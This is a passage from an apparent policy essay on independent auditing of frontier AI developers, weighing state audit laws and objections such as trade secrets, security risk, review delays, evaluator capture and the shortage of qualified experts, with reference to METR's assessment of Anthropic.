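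State law may eventually require more. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's security and decision-making than its models, which the company may replace within months. A registry can help exclude unqualified auditors, but if developers still choose their auditor from the list, a lenient one will find plenty of clients, particularly once approval depends on the audit's result.

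The completed work so far is mainly METR's assessments of Anthropic and its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. As of mid-November, OpenAI's pilots had only been announced, with reports to follow. None of this work has yet tested what happens when a reviewer can block a release.

### Objections to outside review

Companies worry most about their secrets. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go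 faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

That is a reasonable ground for keeping the details from the public, but a regulator or a second evaluator could still read the full report under the same secrecy rules. METR's right to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out also helps, since a company that redacts too much will at least look as if it has something to hide.

Each evaluator given access also adds a security risk, because a spy could bribe or hack them. Anthropic withholds model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its rivals. The risk is lower when evaluators work on company hardware, and Anthropic's METR team is kept separate even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Six extra people also add little to the risk from a company's own staff, many of whom have similar access.

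Reviews can be slow. METR released its review of the August report on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If each release had to wait that long, a developer would lose much of a model's commercial life and be under more pressure to choose a quick, lenient reviewer. Evaluators can avoid much of the delay by working alongside the developer during training.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for evaluators to start early. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may still want time before publication to fix what evaluators find. OpenAI has proposed this as one of its principles, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Such a delay is sensible for a security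 hole, as long as the company can't extend it until the finding no longer matters.

Even an unpaid evaluator can become too friendly with a company, because it needs the company's permission to return and its staff may hope for jobs there. Waiting periods before job moves and public funding would reduce this dependence. METR criticised Anthropic's February report and still received more access afterwards, which is encouraging. But Anthropic didn't need METR's approval to release anything, so the criticism did it little harm. If a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars had depended on METR's verdict, Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to look for a more lenient evaluator.

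The shortage of experts is probably the hardest objection to answer. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took some fifteen interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

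Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation, and consortia that pool different kinds of expertise. Steady central funding would let evaluators hire and train people before a law creates the demand. If the law comes first, developers will need far more reviews than existing evaluators can provide, and new firms will compete for the work. In Gujarat, such competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.
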